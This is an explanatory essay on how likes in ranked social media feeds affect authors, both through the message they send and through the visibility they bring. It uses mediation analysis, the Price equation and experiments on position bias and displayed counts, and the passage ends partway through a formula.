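# Separating what a reward teaches from the visibility it brings in ranked feedback systems

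## What a like does in a ranked feed

A ranked feed is a list of posts that a platform sorts separately for each reader, starting with the posts it expects that reader to react to. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) all have one. A like shows the author that a reader approved of the post, and it also helps determine how many other people see the post. Either effect can change what happens next, and a researcher who only counts likes cannot tell which one did.

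Suppose two posts are equally appealing, and 10% of the people who see either one like it. By luck, one gets a few early likes, moves to the top slot and collects 1,000 views, while the other stays lower down and gets 200. They finish with 100 and 20 likes. Anyone who learns from these counts will conclude that the first post is five times better than the second. Learning from likes per view avoids this error, because the rate is 10% for both posts.

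A little luck is enough to start this. If the platform first shows each post to 20 people, it can expect two likes for each, but chance alone will put one post ahead of the other nearly four times in five. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes a simulation in which identical users reshare whatever they see with a fixed probability. In two runs on the same network, the post reaches far more people in one than in the other. Real posts are also hard to predict. The same essay describes a 2016 study of Twitter in which the best model explained no more than half the variance in retweet counts, and did hardly better than a model that ignored the text of the tweet. This is weaker evidence for luck than it may seem, since the model could have missed what readers liked in the text. A fivefold gap is small by the standards of real platforms.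 On TikTok, according to research the essay cites, an account's most viewed video gets on average 64 times the views of its median video.

A like is a reward signal, meaning a reaction that a person or learning system receives for an output. Other reward signals include upvotes, replies, clicks and the scores developers use to train AI models. The content of the signal is what the recipient can learn from it about the output, apart from any change in who sees that output. Exposure is how many people the platform shows an output to, and how prominently. Appeal, which search engine researchers call relevance, is the probability that someone who has seen an output reacts to it. Appeal differs from quality, since a misleading headline can have high appeal. The two posts in the example have the same appeal, but one has five times the exposure of the other.

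### How a feed puts posts in order

The large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute comparison of five platforms, they select a pool of candidate posts, score them with a model, then assemble the feed from the scores with some adjustments. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, explains how Facebook does this. The system gathers posts from a reader's friends, pages and groups, and a lightweight model cuts them down to about 500. Larger models then predict how the reader would respond to each post, and the system uses these predictions to score and sort the posts. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes almost the same procedure, with a first cut to about 700 posts.

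The simplest version of the score comes from Twitter as it was some years ago. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, write it for an item i and a reader c as

s(i, c) = P(c engages with i | i is shown to c),

and Twitter showed the items in descending order of s. The condition after the bar matters. The score is an estimate of appeal for one particular reader, and the estimate is supposed to hold whether or not the platform has given the item much exposure so far. If the estimate were perfect, the two posts in the example would get the same score from similar readers, and early luck would make no difference to their rank.

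According to the description of the For You feed that X released in May 2026, a model now estimates the probability that the reader will like a post, reply to it, repost it, block its author, report it and so on. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, with negative weights for unwelcome reactions. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that code, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. If the model gives a reader a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like and the reply each add 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023, for a total of about 0.077 from these three terms.

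The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not reactions that have already happened. Antipov's title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", but one reader who copies a link does not add as much to a post's score as 40 readers who like it. For the same reason, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rejects a claim that circulated about X, that one report cancels 468 likes.

The weights also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows the releases, put the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of copying a link at 20 by early December 2026, which lowers the ratio between them from 40 to about 28. Platforms adjust such numbers often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted when Twitter first published its code. The same predicted like can therefore bring a different amount of exposure from one month to the next, which makes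 posts from different periods harder to compare.

Some exposure doesn't depend on the reader's predicted reactions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a rule in X's code that can lift a post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth slot. Another rule lowers the scores of an author who appears repeatedly. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. An author who responds to likes by posting more will therefore tend to get less exposure for each additional post, so likes per post can fall even if the writing hasn't got worse.

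### Where one like goes

A single like reaches the author, the public count and the ranking.

The author usually receives a like as a notification, and learns from it only that at least one reader approved enough to press a button. The notification does not include the readers who saw the post and scrolled past, and without them the author cannot work out the post's appeal. Some platforms do show authors a number of views, but most people watch the likes, which in the example suggest a large difference that does not exist.

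The like also raises a count that later readers can see beside the post. They may take a high count as a sign that the post is worth their time, or they may simply follow the crowd. The displayed-score effect is the influence that a visible count of earlier likes or votes has on later readers, apart from the effect of rank. Rank has to be separated out because posts with high counts usually also sit near the top. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) did this by showing 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed. They rotated the same ten posts through different positions and showed or hid the vote and comment counts. Position changed which posts people chose to read, but the counts had no significant effect. All of the posts were already popular, so the counts may have done little to distinguish them.

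The way a like enters the ranking is less direct than people tend to suppose. X's published formula has no term for the number of likes that a post already has. A like can still move the post, by several paths:

- Facebook's system takes the number of a reader's friends who liked a post as one of its inputs. In Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* the company states that an Instagram post will appear higher in a person's feed if many people have reacted well to it or to similar content.
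- Facebook and X draw some of their candidate posts from what a reader's contacts have engaged with, so a like can bring a post into feeds where it would not otherwise have been eligible.
- The like becomes part of the history of the person who gave it. X's model uses that history to predict what else the person will react to, which may help the author's next post with the same reader.
- Platforms fit their prediction models to records of past reactions, and the like is now one of those records.

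A better rank then brings more likes, because items placed higher are seen more often, and so clicked or liked more often, whatever their appeal. This effect is called position bias. *Paper Skygest* (2026), written by the people who run a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that the rate at which users liked or reposted a post depended strongly on how high it had appeared. When a ranking system chose the order, such a pattern combines position bias with any success the system had in putting better posts on top. Click data have the same problem, and ranking models that learn from clicks inherit it.

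A reward raises a post's rank, the higher rank brings exposure, and the exposure brings more reward. This loop is visibility-driven amplification, and its strength depends on what the ranking takes as input. A feed that sorted posts by their raw number of likes would let an early lead grow unchecked. A feed that estimated appeal correctly would treat 100 likes from 1,000 views as no better than 20 from 200, and would stop favouring the post with more likes. Real feeds presumably fall between these two, since they predict how individual readers will react but use earlier reactions, including those that came from luck, to do so. Outsiders cannot easily establish where, because the published formulas do not show what the trained models have learned.

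### Who learns from the likes

The most familiar learners are human authors. If the post with 100 likes was a joke and the post with 20 was a careful explanation, the author may well write more jokes. It is hard to tell from ordinary platform records whether authors respond this way. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that very active people who write good posts will both spend a lot of time on the platform and receive a lot of engagement, so the two would be correlated even if engagement influenced no one.

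AI agents, which are programs built on language models (systems trained to produce text), can now write posts and comments on their own and read the votes they receive. An agent that keeps a record of its earlier posts and their scores could imitate the ones that did well, as the human author does, and could make the same mistake about the joke. But an agent may have no memory of its scores, in which case likes can change how widely its posts circulate without changing how it writes.

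Engineers also retrain ranking models on what readers clicked or liked, so a model's earlier decisions about position influence the data for its next version. Unlike a human author, a ranking model can normally be trained with logs of which posts the platform displayed, including the ones that got no reaction. But the logs may count a view when the platform loaded a post too far down the page for the reader to see it. If only half of the second post's 200 recorded views were real, it would get about 10 likes instead of 20, and its likes per recorded view would be 5%, although its appeal is still 10%.

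Developers train language models on feedback by making outputs like those people rated well more likely. If the ratings are likes from a ranked feed, and the developer treats 100 likes as five times the reward of 20, training will push the model towards whatever distinguished the post that got 100 likes by luck, even though no reader preferred that post. This can happen without the model having any desire for attention or being connected to the feed during training.

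### Different causes, different remedies

The *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* essay says that politicians in the United States became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Politicians may have read the likes as approval and changed their style to get more of them, or they may have cared less about approval than about the size of the audience. Readers could also have seen more incivility even if no politician changed how they wrote, if the feed gave more room to those who were already uncivil. In causal inference terms, the first would be a direct effect of the reward, the second would work through exposure, and the third would involve no learning by politicians.

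A platform that wanted more civil political discussion would have to know which of these effects was causing the trouble. Removing public like counts removes the displayed-score effect but leaves the ranking unchanged, and authors who still get notifications still learn that people liked their posts. In a chronological feed, which Facebook and Instagram both offer, a like no longer changes the order of posts, but it still reaches the author and adds to the count. Such a feed would help if the trouble came from exposure, but would do much less for authors who are seeking approval from the readers they already have.

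Changing the ranking also affects readers in ways that hiding a number does not. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises a study of nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the For You feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed, so a platform that reverses a ranking change may not reverse its effects on readers.

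Mick describes a narrower measure, in which X labels posts that fish for replies. X says that predicted replies then stop counting towards the post's rank, so the author would still receive replies but without the exposure they used to bring. Mick could not confirm that the final switch for this rule was on, but such a rule would separate the message of a reaction from the visibility it brings more cleanly than most platform changes do. TikTok has done roughly the opposite. According to the institute's comparison of five platforms, it sometimes guarantees a creator a minimum number of views to keep that person posting. This gives exposure without waiting for approval, which only makes sense if the company believes that exposure alone can motivate authors.

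Hiding like counts or switching to a chronological feed will not repair the data that developers have already collected for a language model trained on likes. The developers would have to change the training reward, for instance by replacing likes with likes per view and correcting for position where they can. Nobody can change a human author's reward in this way, but a platform could at least show views next to likes.

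## Splitting a reward's effect into message and exposure

A platform could measure how a like affects authors by adding one like to each of a few randomly chosen new posts and counting how many posts their authors write in the following week. Random selection makes these authors similar on average to everyone else, so if they write more than the others, the added like is the reason. The result would not show how the like worked, because the author saw the like and it also moved the post up the ranking.

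### The paths from a like to the next post

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows between them, and each arrow runs from a cause to something it affects. In a ranked feed the main chain is

appeal → early reward → rank → exposure → later reward → next behaviour.

This is visibility-driven amplification followed by the author's response, which may be to write more or to write differently. Several other arrows skip parts of the chain:

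- Early reward affects next behaviour directly, because the author sees the notification. This arrow carries the content of the signal.
- Exposure affects next behaviour without any likes. More viewers bring followers and replies, which may keep an author posting.
- Early reward affects later reward through the visible count, which is the displayed-score effect.
- Appeal affects later reward at any rank, and the talent or effort behind it also affects how much the author posts.

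Assigning extra likes at random makes them independent of a post's appeal, so it gives better evidence of a like's effect than ordinary records do. It leaves the other causal links in place, including the one from a like to the post's exposure.

Hacker News, a site where people vote on links about programming, uses a formula to turn upvotes into rank. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives it as (u − 1)^0.8 / (age + 2)^1.8, multiplied by a penalty for certain articles, where u is the number of upvotes and age is in hours. He looked at articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Their scores were nearly the same, so their starting positions depended mostly on which other articles they were competing with. Those that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for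 the second page and 4 for the third. The hour of submission might explain some of this difference, since it affects both the competition and the number of voters, but a large advantage remained after Stoddard controlled for time and day. Because the articles had all received the same early reward of three upvotes, most of the gap must come from exposure.

### Views times appeal

The arrow from exposure to later reward follows a simple rule:

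expected likes = views × appeal.

An author's likes per post can rise because the posts get more views or because readers like the writing better.

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, used this rule to analyse votes on 100 science stories, which they showed to each participant in a new random order. The probability of a vote for story s at position p is r_s × v_p, where r_s is the story's appeal and v_p is the probability that a person looks at that position. They found that appeal varied about fivefold between stories, and that the top position got about five times as much attention as a middle one. Because the votes depend only on the product, doubling every r and halving every v would fit the data equally well, so Hogg and Lerman had to fix the scale by setting v to 1 at the top. Their estimates show how stories compare with one another, but the absolute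 level of appeal depends on that choice.

Separating the factors is harder when nobody has randomised the order. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, studied about 290,000 users of the Russian network VKontakte and found that they were more likely to like a post when friends of their friends had liked it. The likes may have made the post more attractive, or the feed may have shown popular posts to more people. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov had no record of what the feeds contained, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the network effect from a post's general popularity.

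Likes per view are a better measure than total likes, but they depend on who the viewers are. Suppose 200 of an author's regular readers see a post and 10% like it. The platform then shows it to 800 strangers, of whom 4% like it. The post now has 52 likes from 1,000 views, a rate of 5.2%. The rate fell only because the audience changed, but an author watching it would think the post had got worse.

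A similar problem affects attempts to split changes in behaviour by arithmetic. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, reports an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly drawn posts and kept 6 million others as a control group. Over a month the treated users viewed 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer. Kalra writes the number of toxic shares as a product of three factors:

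(toxic fraction of views) × (posts shared) × (toxic fraction of shares ÷ toxic fraction of views).

She interprets these as exposure, disengagement from the platform, and behaviour. Toxic shares per toxic view rose by 18%, which she takes as a sign that users seek out content they already prefer. That may well be right, but the product is an arithmetic identity and holds whatever the cause. Someone who always shares two toxic posts a month would also have a higher ratio after seeing fewer toxic posts, even though their sharing hadn't changed.

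### Direct and exposure-mediated effects

To define the effects exactly, let V(1) be the number of views a post gets with the added like and V(0) the number it gets without it. Let Y(r, v) be the number of posts the author writes next week after receiving r added likes and v views. These are potential outcomes, meaning the results that would follow under each condition, although only one condition ever occurs for a given post. Taking averages over posts,

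total effect = Y(1, V(1)) − Y(0, V(0))

direct effect = Y(1, V(0)) − Y(0, V(0))

exposure-mediated effect = Y(1, V(1)) − Y(1, V(0)).

The direct and exposure-mediated effects add up to the total effect. Textbooks such as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) call them the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect, respectively.

Suppose an added like improves a post's rank enough to bring 40 extra views. At an appeal of 10%, those views produce four more likes. Each like the author receives, whether added or earned, raises next week's output by 0.02 posts. The extra views also bring followers and replies, which add another 0.03 posts. The total effect is then

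0.02 + 4 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.13 posts.

The direct effect is 0.02 and the exposure-mediated effect is 0.11. The lottery would measure their sum, 0.13. That is the right number for a platform that wants to know what happens when it adds a like to a post, but it is 6.5 times the effect of what the author learned from the like itself.

In this example, most of the exposure-mediated effect is also learning. The author learns from the four later likes that readers approved, and this accounts for 0.08 of the 0.11. However, this learning depends on the ranking and would disappear in a feed where likes did not move posts. The example leaves out the displayed-score effect. If the same viewers liked the post because they saw a higher count, the extra likes would belong to the direct effect, because exposure would not have changed.

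Running a bigger lottery does not help. Let a be the effect of each like and b the effect of everything else that exposure brings. The experiment shows that the author received five more likes and wrote 0.13 more posts, so

5a + b = 0.13.

The true values in the example, a = 0.02 and b = 0.03, satisfy this equation. So do a = 0.026 and b = 0, where authors respond only to likes, and a = 0 and b = 0.13, where authors learn nothing from likes. More data would make the estimate of 0.13 more precise without showing which pair is correct, so the total effect is identifiable but a is not. A researcher who divides the total by the five likes gets 0.026, which is closer to the true a than 0.13 is, but this assumes that b is zero. The same assumption matters when researchers use the lottery as an instrument for the number of likes.

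The split can also depend on the exposure level at which the message effect is measured. An author may notice one extra like on a post that few people saw but overlook it on a popular one. If the message effect of the added like is 0.02 posts at low exposure and only 0.005 at high exposure, the total effect of 0.13 can be split into 0.02 for message and 0.11 for exposure, or equally well into 0.005 and 0.125. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) allows for this by defining each effect twice, once for each value of the treatment.

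The troublesome quantity is Y(1, V(0)), the outcome when the author receives the like but the post gets the views it would have had without the like. No post in an ordinary lottery is in this position. Statisticians call this a cross-world outcome because it combines what happens under two different treatments. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes Robins and Richardson's alternative, which divides the treatment into components that an experimenter could set separately.

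Likes suit this approach unusually well because a platform can control the notification and the ranking input separately. In the example, notifying the author of an added like without counting it in the ranking would produce 0.02 extra posts. Counting the like without notifying the author would produce 0.11, and doing both would produce 0.13. Researchers could then test each component directly instead of reasoning about an outcome that nobody can produce.

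### Why controlling for views can fail

Most researchers cannot operate those switches. Because the direct effect is defined with exposure held fixed, they may instead compare only posts that ended up with about the same number of views. But the added like helps some posts get views they would not otherwise have earned, so posts with and without the added like differ in other respects even when their views are equal.

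Suppose half of all posts are weak, with an appeal of 0.05, and half are strong, with an appeal of 0.20. The platform shows each post to 20 early viewers, and any post with at least three likes goes to the top slot. The lottery comes after the early viewers have reacted, so a post that receives the added like needs only two of its own. The binomial distribution gives these results:

| | Strong posts that reach the top | Weak posts that reach the top | Strong posts as a share of those at the top |
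|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added like | 79% | 8% | 91% |
| With the added like | 93% | 26% | 78% |

The added like helps weak posts most in reaching the top, since many strong posts would have got there anyway. Suppose a strong post's author writes five posts the next week, a weak post's author writes three, and the added like raises either number by 0.02. Among posts at the top, authors average 4.83 new posts without the added like and 4.58 with it. The like appears to have reduced the average by a quarter of a post, although it increased each author's output by 0.02.

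Comparing only the posts that missed the top is also biased against the like. Among these posts, 18% of those without the added like are strong, compared with 9% of those with it, even though the lottery assigned the like to strong and weak posts equally often.

Epidemiologists know this problem from the birthweight paradox, in which maternal smoking can seem to protect babies of low birthweight. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* explains that if the mother of such a baby did not smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, possibly malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be much more dangerous than smoking. Likewise, a post that reached the top without the added like probably got there because it was good.

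Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that this bias can have any size and either sign. They reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 had controlled for, or selected on, something the treatment could have affected. Those studies lost part of the benefit of randomising.

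In the example, a researcher could still recover the direct effect for many posts by using the likes each post had earned before the lottery. Posts that had earned three or more go to the top with or without the added like, so comparing those that received it with those that didn't holds exposure fixed. The comparison is still random because the likes were earned before the lottery. This method fails for posts that had earned exactly two likes, about 16% of the total. They always go to the top with the added like and never without it, so the two groups never have equal exposure. For these posts, the researcher would have to assume that the added like has the same direct effect on their authors as on other authors.

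### Learning and selection

Many studies measure what people see on a platform, such as the share of posts expressing outrage, and do not follow individual authors. As with the uncivil politicians, that share can rise without any change in how people write.

Suppose two groups of authors post equally often, and outrage appears in 50% of one group's posts and 10% of the other's. If each group gets half of the views, 30% of views go to posts containing outrage. The platform then changes its ranking so that the angrier group gets 80% of the views, and the share going to outrage rises to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. This increase of 12 percentage points comes entirely from selection, because every author is writing exactly as before. Someone who studied only the feeds could wrongly conclude that rewarding outrage had taught authors to express more of it.

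The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, separates such changes from changes in the authors themselves. In the form given in *The Price equation program* (2018) it is

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here, z is a group's outrage rate, Δz is the change in that rate, and w is the group's new share of views divided by its old share. The covariance measures selection, and the last term averages the changes within groups. In the example, w is 1.6 for the angrier group and 0.4 for the calmer one. The covariance is 0.12 and Δz is zero for both groups, so selection accounts for all 12 points.

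If the calmer group also learned to post more outrage, going from 10% to 20%, the last term would add 2 points. The same rise in the angrier group would add 8, because that group now gets four times as many views as the calmer one. A study that weights posts by views will therefore count the same amount of learning more heavily in the group with more views. Sampling what authors wrote, including posts that hardly anyone saw, is a better way to find out whether they changed.

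The last term can also reflect selection within a group rather than learning. If the ranking shows mostly a group's angriest posts, the group's outrage rate among views rises even though its writing stays the same. *The Price equation program* describes how to remove this selection by applying the equation again inside each group. The term is a remainder, and a researcher needs other evidence to say what is in it. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022), which applies the equation to rules in online communities, however, treats the whole term as stochastic forces.

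Following the same people over time removes selection between authors, but their behaviour can still change for reasons other than rewards. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak, in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, compared newcomers' first comments in political communities on Reddit with the same people's earlier comments elsewhere. Those first comments, written before anyone in the new community could have voted on them, already nearly matched its level of toxicity. The newcomers also kept their old habits in other political communities. They must have picked up the norm before commenting, perhaps by reading, and a study that began counting votes after they joined could easily have attributed the change to votes.

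### What mediation analysis assumes

Mediation analysis estimates direct and mediated effects from data in which an experimenter has randomised the treatment but not the mediator, which here is exposure. Imai and colleagues prove that this is possible under a condition called sequential ignorability. For an added like, it requires that

- the like is unrelated to what the author would do under any combination of likes and views, and to the views the post would get, once the researcher has accounted for what was known beforehand;
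- among posts that received the same treatment and looked alike beforehand, the number of views is unrelated to what their authors would do at any given number of views;
- every level of exposure is possible both with and without the added like.

If these conditions hold, the researcher compares authors with and without the added like at each level of views, then averages the differences, weighting each level by how common it is among posts without the added like. This is the same comparison that failed for the top slot, but done separately for each group of posts that looked alike at the start. It works only if the researcher knows enough to find posts that really were alike.

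Assigning likes by lottery guarantees only the condition on the like. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) points out that no experiment, even a randomised one, can enforce the condition on the mediator in the same way. A ranked feed violates that condition by design, because it gives more exposure to posts that readers are expected to react to, and people who write such posts may post more or less than others. A rule with a sharp cutoff, such as three likes for the top slot, also rules out some combinations of like and exposure.

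The platform's staff are in a better position than outsiders because the platform has every input the ranking uses, so they could account for all of them. But Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that engineers often drop some of these inputs from later models. They simulated a team that used a feature to choose recommendations for one day, then left it out of the next model to save engineering work. That model misjudged how likely people were to click, and the click rate fell. The click rate recovered a day later, when the training data no longer came from recommendations based on the missing feature.

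An added like may also affect the author in ways that alter exposure. A pleased author might return to the site and answer comments, which could bring the post more viewers and also get the author back into the habit of writing. Imai and colleagues' result does not cover cases where the treatment itself produces a common cause of exposure and behaviour, even if the researcher measures that cause. Each later like is another such common cause, because it both encourages the author and affects who sees the post next.

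Yin and Hong (2019), in *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, faced the same problem at Etsy, an online marketplace with hundreds of pages and modules. Changing a recommendation module sometimes increased clicks on recommendations, reduced clicks on search results and had no clear effect on purchases. They wanted to know how much the lost search clicks had offset the benefit, but the change could also affect behaviour on many other pages, and measuring them all was impractical. Their method uses two linear regressions and assumes that all the relationships involved, measured or not, are linear. That assumption seems much less plausible for a ranked feed, where one more like may leave a post's position unchanged or send it to the top.

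Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In the top-slot example, differences between authors lowered the estimate by about 0.27 posts, more than 13 times the direct effect of 0.02. When the message of a single like has such a small effect, even a small part of such a bias is enough to reverse the estimate's sign.

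### When posts compete for the same slots

Mediation analysis also assumes no interference, meaning that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's mediator or outcome. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) states this assumption explicitly. In a ranked feed, an added like moves one post up and others down. A post's outcome then depends on the likes the platform gave to every competing post, so the definitions above are incomplete because they include only the post's own like.

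If readers' total attention is fixed, the views a post gains from an added like are lost by other posts. These losses hardly matter when a few likes are added among millions of posts, because they are spread thinly. They matter a great deal if the platform adds a like to half of all posts, so that each of these posts gains 40 views and each of the others loses 40. With the numbers used earlier, authors who receive the added like write 0.13 more posts than they would without the experiment. The others lose four likes and some followers, and write 0.11 fewer posts. The measured difference is 0.24 posts, almost twice the effect of adding a like to a single post. If the platform gave every post an added like, the ranking would stay the same, nobody would gain views, and authors would write only 0.02 more posts.

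Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, found large errors of this kind on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. The company tested a new algorithm for promoted videos on a random half of the creators. Videos under the new algorithm received 56% of the exposures and reached different kinds of viewers. For one outcome, the usual comparison of averages showed a significant improvement, although the algorithm had made that outcome worse.

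Zhan and colleagues correct for this with a model much like views times appeal. Each candidate video has a score, and its chance of being shown is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the candidates. Multiplying this chance by the viewer's expected response gives the expected outcome. If a new algorithm adds the same amount to every score, all the chances stay the same, but in an experiment that adds it to only half the scores, those videos will get more views.

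The error tends to grow where position matters most. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) reports that in marketplace searches, where booking one item means not booking another, simple item-level experiments systematically overstate effects because competition is concentrated in the positions that get the most attention. Researchers can allow for interference by specifying which other treatments matter to each unit, such as the share of a post's competitors that received a like. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) calls this specification an exposure mapping and notes that researchers can't be certain of the right one before launch. On a large platform, a post's competitors change with every reader and every refresh.

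To check their model, Zhan and colleagues divided creators and viewers into three separate groups, and viewers saw only creators in their own group. They used only the new algorithm in the first group and only the old one in the second, and ran the ordinary experiment in the third. Their corrected estimates came close to the difference between the first two groups, while the ordinary estimates did not. A platform could test likes the same way by adding a like to every post in one group and to none in another. If the ranking order and total attention stayed the same, the difference in posting would be close to the direct effect. Few platforms are likely to do this often, because splitting the market leaves creators with smaller audiences and viewers with less suitable videos.

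## How rank and visible scores change readers' reactions

Authors learn from the likes readers give, which depend partly on where a post appears and the score shown beside it. Researchers have tried to separate position bias from the effect of the displayed score by reordering lists, hiding counts and adding votes at random.

### A list of 100 stories

Hogg and Lerman recruited the readers of their 100 science stories through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay, and showed them each story's title and summary. For 12 cents, the workers recommended stories they thought reported important scientific topics. They could click a title to read the full text, but only about a quarter ever did.

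The stories appeared in one of three orders, and in some runs the button beside each story showed how many earlier participants had voted for it. The table gives the number of people in each condition. Where it gives two numbers, the condition had two separate runs, each starting from zero votes.

| Order of the stories | Counts hidden | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| New random order for each person | 199 | not run |
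| Same fixed order for everyone | 217 | 192 and 211 |
| Most recent vote first | 286 and 193 | 200 and 210 |

Hogg and Lerman used the random order to fit their model of appeal r times visibility v. They chose the values that made the observed votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For one participant, the quantity to maximise is

L = Σ log(r_s v_p) over the stories voted for + Σ log(1 − r_s v_p) over the rest,

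where p is the position at which that person saw story s. They added this up over all 199 people. If a story gets few votes wherever it appears, the fit lowers its appeal, and if a position gets few votes whatever story is there, the fit lowers that position's visibility. With only 1,873 votes to estimate about 200 numbers, Hogg and Lerman also penalised solutions in which visibility jumped between neighbouring positions or appeal varied a great deal between stories.

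To check the model, Hogg and Lerman predicted the votes of 1,319 other people who had seen the stories in different orders without counts. The predictions for individual stories were usually within about 30%. When the list put the most popular stories first, a simpler model that treated all stories as equally appealing did slightly better than the full model. Its average error was about 24%, compared with 28% for the full model and 46% for a model that left out position. Position predicts votes so well in such a list partly because it reflects how many people liked each story.

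Hogg and Lerman also used the fitted model to predict how many votes stories would get without displayed counts, and compared this with the votes they received when counts were visible. Relative to the predictions, the stories with the highest counts got about twice as many votes as those with the lowest. The corresponding ratio was three for appeal and four for position, and they conclude that displayed counts mattered about half as much as either.

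This probably overstates the usual effect of a count. For appeal and position, Hogg and Lerman compared the top and bottom quarters of the stories and positions. For counts, they divided the range of values into four equal parts. Of the 81,300 times someone was shown a story, 94% fell into the lowest part and only 165 into the highest. They therefore compared the effect of a rare difference in counts with the effects of ordinary differences in appeal and position.

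Errors in the estimated appeal could also inflate the effect. If the model underestimates how much people like a story, that story will tend to have a high count and get more votes than the model predicts, even if nobody looks at the count. The penalty on large differences in appeal makes this more likely, because it pulls down the estimates for the best stories.

The fixed order gives better evidence that counts have some effect, because votes could not change a story's position. When people could see the counts, votes were spread more unequally across stories, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. In the order that put the most recently voted story first, a similar increase in inequality could have come partly from position.

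### Votes per opened story

Participants who opened a story's full text voted for it 50% of the time when vote counts were hidden and 66% of the time when they were shown. Hogg and Lerman take this as evidence that the counts changed people's preferences. Most individual stories also got more votes per opening when counts were shown, so they rejected the explanation that the counts had simply led people to open better stories. However, the people who opened a given story may have differed between the two conditions.

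Suppose 100 people open a story when no counts are shown. Half are keen on it and vote for it 80% of the time, and the other half are curious and vote for it 20% of the time, so 50% of them vote for it overall. In the experiment, people who opened at least one story opened an average of 4.3 without counts and 2.5 with them, a drop of 42%. If the same drop leaves 44 keen people and 14 curious ones, they cast about 38 votes. The share who vote rises to 66%, although everyone likes the story as much as before.

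The counts were also relevant to the question Hogg and Lerman asked. Someone who is unsure whether a story reports an important topic can reasonably treat 30 earlier votes as evidence that it does, without finding the story any more interesting. To show that counts change what people think of a story they have read, an experimenter would have to assign each person stories to read, then show the counts to a random half of the readers.

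### Download counts with and without a ranking

The table lacks a condition with visible counts in a random order, which would have shown the effect of counts separately from that of position. Salganik, Dodds and Watts had already run such a condition with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world, so each song had eight separate chances to become a hit.

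In the first experiment, each person saw the songs in a grid, in a new random order. Downloads did not affect a song's position, so earlier visitors could influence later ones only through the displayed download counts. In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than in the group without counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. These results are clear evidence that seeing the counts affected which songs people downloaded.

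In the second experiment, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Inequality and unpredictability both increased further, which Salganik and colleagues attribute to stronger social influence. But visitors who ignored the counts and started at the top of the list would have produced much the same result. Hogg and Lerman say that in their earlier experiments, order alone could explain much of the inequality and unpredictability that others had attributed to social influence.

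The change from a grid to a column makes the two music experiments harder to compare. Each experiment had a group that saw the songs in the same layout but in random order and without download counts, which allows for any effect of the layout alone. Position may still matter more in a long column than in a grid. A list sorted by downloads with the counts hidden would have shown how much effect the ranking had on its own.

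In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed people the reverse of the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Song quality cannot explain this, because the inversion gave the highest counts to the songs people had liked least. But if the list is sorted by count, inverting the counts does not separate their effect from the effect of position.

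A mathematical model in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) shows how the two effects can combine. The probability that the next purchase is product i is proportional to

v_i × q_i × d_i^r,

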